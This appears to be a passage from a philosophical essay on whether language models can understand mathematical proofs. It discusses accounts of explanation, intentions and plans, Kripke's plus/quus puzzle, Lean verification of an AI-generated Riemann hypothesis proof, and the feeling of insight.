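The reader matters more in some accounts than in others. The reader matters least in Steiner's, because whether n² + kn is always even depends on the parity of k no matter who is reading. Kitcher's account favors few argument patterns, and a reader who can remember a thousand rules may not mind having many. Lange's account depends on the reader most, because an explanation has to match what is striking about the theorem. If nothing about the sixteen calculator numbers is striking to a model, a proof may have nothing to explain to it. Researchers could get some idea of what is striking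 to a model by measuring the probability it assigns to a result before they show it the proof.

One response is to set the criteria by the model's own limits. But on Letovsky's measure, a model that has memorized a theorem could "prove" it in one line by citing it, and the theorem would then count as perfectly comprehensible. Letovsky suggests compressing the library together with the proof, which helps because a library that stores every theorem separately is very long. But this still measures how compactly the model stores mathematics, and a compact library could include theorems whose reasons the model doesn't grasp.

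It seems better to hold every reader to the same standard but allow different proofs to meet it for different readers. Researchers could have a model read either the case proof or the factor proof, then ask it about other coefficients and about products of three factors. If the model answers better after reading the case proof, that proof explains the theorem better to that model, even if every mathematician on the panel prefers the factor proof. This would still be a criterion of understanding, because the reader gains the control over a reason that Hills requires of people. The case proof shouldn't count as the better explanation if the model only predicts its wording more easily.

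We don't know how much the preferences of models and people differ. Physics World describes a problem posed by Paul Erdős that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, starting from his probabilistic framing. A language model used a different approach and found a proof less than a page long. People find that proof elegant, so unfamiliar methods can still suit human readers.

Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, complains that models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's proofs because the originals can be hard to follow. Such writing might suit a reader whose limits differ from a human's, or the model might have failed to identify which steps matter. To find out, researchers could test whether models learn more from the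 original proofs or the rewritten ones.

### Plans without a planner

Hamami and Morris describe a proof's plan as a tree of intentions, which its author builds by practical reasoning. If a model has no intentions, its proofs would seem to have no plan for anyone to understand.

Hamami and Morris discuss this case. Their example is a proof by NaturalProver, a language model from 2022, that

|z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ| ≤ |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|

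for complex numbers, where |z| is the distance of z from zero. For 3 and 4i, this says that 5 is at most 7. The model starts from the known result for two numbers and uses induction to add one number at a time. Hamami and Morris assume that no planning produced this proof, but they think people can understand it anyway, by reading it *as if* a rational planner had written it. Twice in the induction step, the model writes the same expression on two lines in a row. A reader looking for a plan can find no purpose for the repeated lines, but can easily ignore them.

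This answer is about people who read a model's proofs, and it leaves open whether a model could itself understand a proof. Tanswell and Berg consider a more hostile argument, that a language model that writes "We need to show" is only imitating mathematics and the phrase doesn't report a plan. They have some sympathy with it but worry that it excludes AI by definition, and they note that it is controversial to assume that an AI can't have intentions.

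Whether the phrase reflects a plan also depends partly on what happens inside the model. Researchers have found small networks that represent a goal before acting on it, and language models that prepare for a word before writing it. Nobody has shown that a model plans a proof in this way, but it is too early to rule it out.

Hamami and Morris's definitions suggest a functional reading, on which an intention is whatever plays the right role. They define practical reasoning as a process that starts with an intention to show something and produces a subplan, and they say it is closely related to the tactics that theorem-proving programs use. On this reading, a state of a model is an intention to show that n² + 3n is even for odd n if it makes the model look for ways to show this, persists while the model does so, and stops guiding the model once the result is established. Researchers could test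 for such a state by adding a proof of the odd case to the start of the text. A model with the intention should use that result and move on, while a model that is only continuing a familiar kind of text might prove the odd case again.

The functional reading must require that the choice of subplan depends on what would help prove the goal, because on Hamami and Morris's account the reader has to reason from the goal to the subplan. Otherwise, a simple program could qualify by keeping a list of goals and always splitting a claim about whole numbers into even and odd cases. It would do this even when asked to show that n³ + 2n is a multiple of 3, where the split doesn't help. With this requirement, the functional reading seems to keep what matters for understanding a proof.

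Tanswell and Berg point out that mathematicians assume an author is writing in good faith, which lets them skim routine passages. They think good faith requires real intentions, so readers can't trust a model in the same way. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that models can't understand proofs, because an author can understand a proof perfectly and still write in bad faith.

Reading a proof also requires less than writing one. Hamami and Morris compare a written proof to a newspaper report of a bank robbery. A reader of the report can work out the robbers' plan, and why each step made sense, without intending to rob a bank. Similarly, a model that reads a proof needs to represent the author's goals and work out why the subplans serve them, but it doesn't need to have those goals itself.

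### Plus or quus?

Tanswell and Berg's main argument is about rules. It adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which agrees with addition up to some enormous number N that nobody has ever reached. Above that, it might give

a quus b = 5 whenever a + b is greater than N.

Every sum that anyone has ever checked fits both "plus" and "quus". Applied to models, the argument goes roughly like this:

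1. A model learns from a finite number of examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, which disagree about other cases.
3. We can only ever check a finite number of the model's answers, so those answers also fit many rules.
4. However good the model's record is, it can't show that the model's next answer will fit the rule we have in mind.

Even with small numbers, a model's answers might fit a rule on which 2 + 2 is 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's reliability can give us only probabilistic support for a theorem. They compare this support to the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it as likely as we want that a number is prime but can't prove that it is.

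Their conclusion is about what people can learn from a model's answers, so it doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition or anything else. They also don't argue that a model couldn't follow a rule.

An obvious objection is that the same argument applies to people. Everyone has learned addition from a finite number of examples, and nobody has checked more than a finite number of anyone's sums. Tanswell and Berg answer that they aren't arguing for general skepticism. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely pick up deviant concepts and are easy to correct when they do. Models, however, have behaved strangely. Early ones could reliably prove that √2 is irrational but often failed with √3, √8 or √23.

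This answer makes their conclusion depend on how models behave. But they also say the conclusion would hold even if a model got every test case right. If models stopped making strange mistakes, we would have less reason to treat them differently from people. We would still have a reason to expect other people to go on as we do, besides their record so far, and we may have no such reason for a model.

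Evidence from inside a model could provide one. It can't refute the argument, because experiments on activations are finite too. A researcher who finds a circuit that adds correctly in a thousand experiments can still imagine another part of the model taking over in the next one. But the evidence can make particular deviations much less likely. For 2 + 2 to come out as 5 only on line 1,389, information about the line number has to reach the part of the model that adds. Researchers can look for that connection and alter the encoded line number to see whether the answer changes.

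Very small networks can be checked more thoroughly. Anyone can test the network that adds modulo 113 by running it on every possible input, and a compact proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network that picks the largest of four numbers. Such a proof is a mathematical justification that doesn't rely on the network's record. No one has a comparable proof for a model that can read mathematical proofs.

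Even good evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. Idrissi points out that a system might perform differently after an update or on a new subject, and recommends continuing independent checks of both people and models. Researchers testing proof understanding should at least vary the size of the numbers and the position of the question in the text.

Lean offers a different kind of protection, because its checker will reject the faulty step if a model uses a deviant concept of addition in a Lean proof. Tanswell and Berg reply that if a model translated the proof from ordinary language, the translation might not match the original. This has apparently happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof doesn't correspond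 to the written one.

The Riemann proof avoids this problem because no published written proof existed to translate. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the right statement, so the theorem is proved even if Claude had deviant concepts while writing the code. Such concepts would still affect whether Claude understands the proof, and a model could keep correcting its code in response to Lean's error messages without losing them.

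### Must a proof make sense to people?

De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Riemann code is a proof in the full sense. They say that mathematicians value proofs for giving readers reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, since readers can in principle check the proof themselves. For this to work, they argue, people must be able to grasp the ideas in a proof and share them with one another. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of 17 million lines of code is trusting the programs that checked that code and the people who ran them.

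This accurately describes how most people know that the hypothesis is true, but it also applies to some human proofs. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Tanswell and Berg note that no individual could survey all of it, and that even the mathematicians involved expected it to contain errors, yet the community accepted it. De Toffoli and Duede could say that a reader could check the classification in principle, but a patient enough reader could also check the Lean code, since every step follows a fixed rule. Their case against the code therefore has to rest on its failure to give people insight.

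That failure may be temporary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written proof was 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge expected most of those pages to turn out to be unnecessary. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk about the proof in Cambridge on December 1.

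AI proofs also vary greatly. On the day Alpöge released the code, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were, starting with a human-readable proof about the Euler equations and ending with the Riemann proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

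A human author does not guarantee a correct proof either. Also on November 20, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) make a related argument that doesn't depend on how we define "proof". They argue that being correct, in the sense that someone could turn the proof into a formal one, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be useful for mathematicians' purposes. Some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable, and a correct proof may teach mathematicians nothing relevant to their goals.

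Weatherall and Wolfson say that by a proof's value they mean its value for the goals mathematicians actually have, in reply to the objection that value is subjective because any proof might interest somebody. They think most of this value lies in the work of producing proofs, which includes finding good definitions and new techniques, rather than in the finished text. That seems right about many research papers, but it undervalues results. As Idrissi says, knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if its proof isn't illuminating, although the work isn't done until someone understands why it's true.

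In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that mathematics should advance public knowledge, not give researchers a rewarding experience. He compares it to medicine, where nobody would accept a delay in curing cancer so that researchers could understand more from their own experiments. He adds that others can study and generalize an AI's proof if people can read and check it. De Toffoli and Duede want something close to that condition, so they and Juhász disagree less about what a good proof is than about whether AI threatens it.

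Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a thought experiment by Daniel Litt, in which superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and get straight to work, because their job is already to try to understand things. An oracle that only identified which theorems were true would be much less welcome, and the mathematician Emily Riehl called that prospect unsatisfactory on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*.

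This debate is about what people get from a proof, which is a separate matter from whether a model understands it. A model could understand a proof that no person can follow, and it could write out the norm proof beautifully from memory without understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede could therefore be right that the Riemann code isn't a proof in the full sense even if Claude completely understands the argument in it.

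However, the debate affects how researchers could test a model. If nobody understands a proof, nobody can label its key idea, draw its plan or judge whether it explains the theorem. Lean could replace some of these human judgments. Researchers could ask a model which parts of the Riemann proof would survive if they weakened a certain lemma, and which would need a new argument, then make the change and see which files Lean still accepts. They should compare the model's predictions with those of a program that only traces which files refer to the lemma, to check that the model is doing more than that. If the model can also identify which broken parts it can repair and explain how, it has some of the abilities on Avigad's list, whether or not any person can do the same for this proof yet.

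### The feeling of insight

Some people would say that understanding is an experience. According to an essay in Boston Review, Aristotle compared the highest kind of understanding to the immediate perception of a triangle, something that step-by-step reasoning can't reach. Many mathematicians will recognize this experience, and it may be what they most want from a proof.

But the feeling isn't a reliable sign of understanding. A student may see the pairing proof for 1 + 2 + … + n, feel that it is suddenly clear, and then try the same trick on the sum of the squares, where the pairs don't have equal totals. An expert can follow a routine induction proof and know exactly why each step is there without feeling anything in particular. We would normally say that the expert understands their proof and the student doesn't quite understand theirs.

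If real understanding includes a conscious experience, as a philosopher could still insist, then experiments on activations couldn't show that a model understands a proof, because there is no agreed test for whether a model has experiences. They could still show that it has everything else that distinguishes the expert from a line-by-line checker. The experience may also matter because people enjoy it. Tanswell and Berg object to leaving proofs to machines partly because doing so gives up the joy of mathematics. That is a good reason for people to keep proving theorems, but it isn't evidence that a model doesn't understand them.

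The feeling of insight may also be useful, for example as a sign to a mathematician that an idea is worth pursuing. Researchers could look for a signal with the same function in a model by comparing its activations just before and after it finds the key idea for a hard problem. They could then remove the difference and see whether the model abandons the idea. If it does, and if adding the same difference makes it persist with a bad idea, the model has a signal that serves part of the function of the feeling of insight. The experiment would not show whether the model feels anything.
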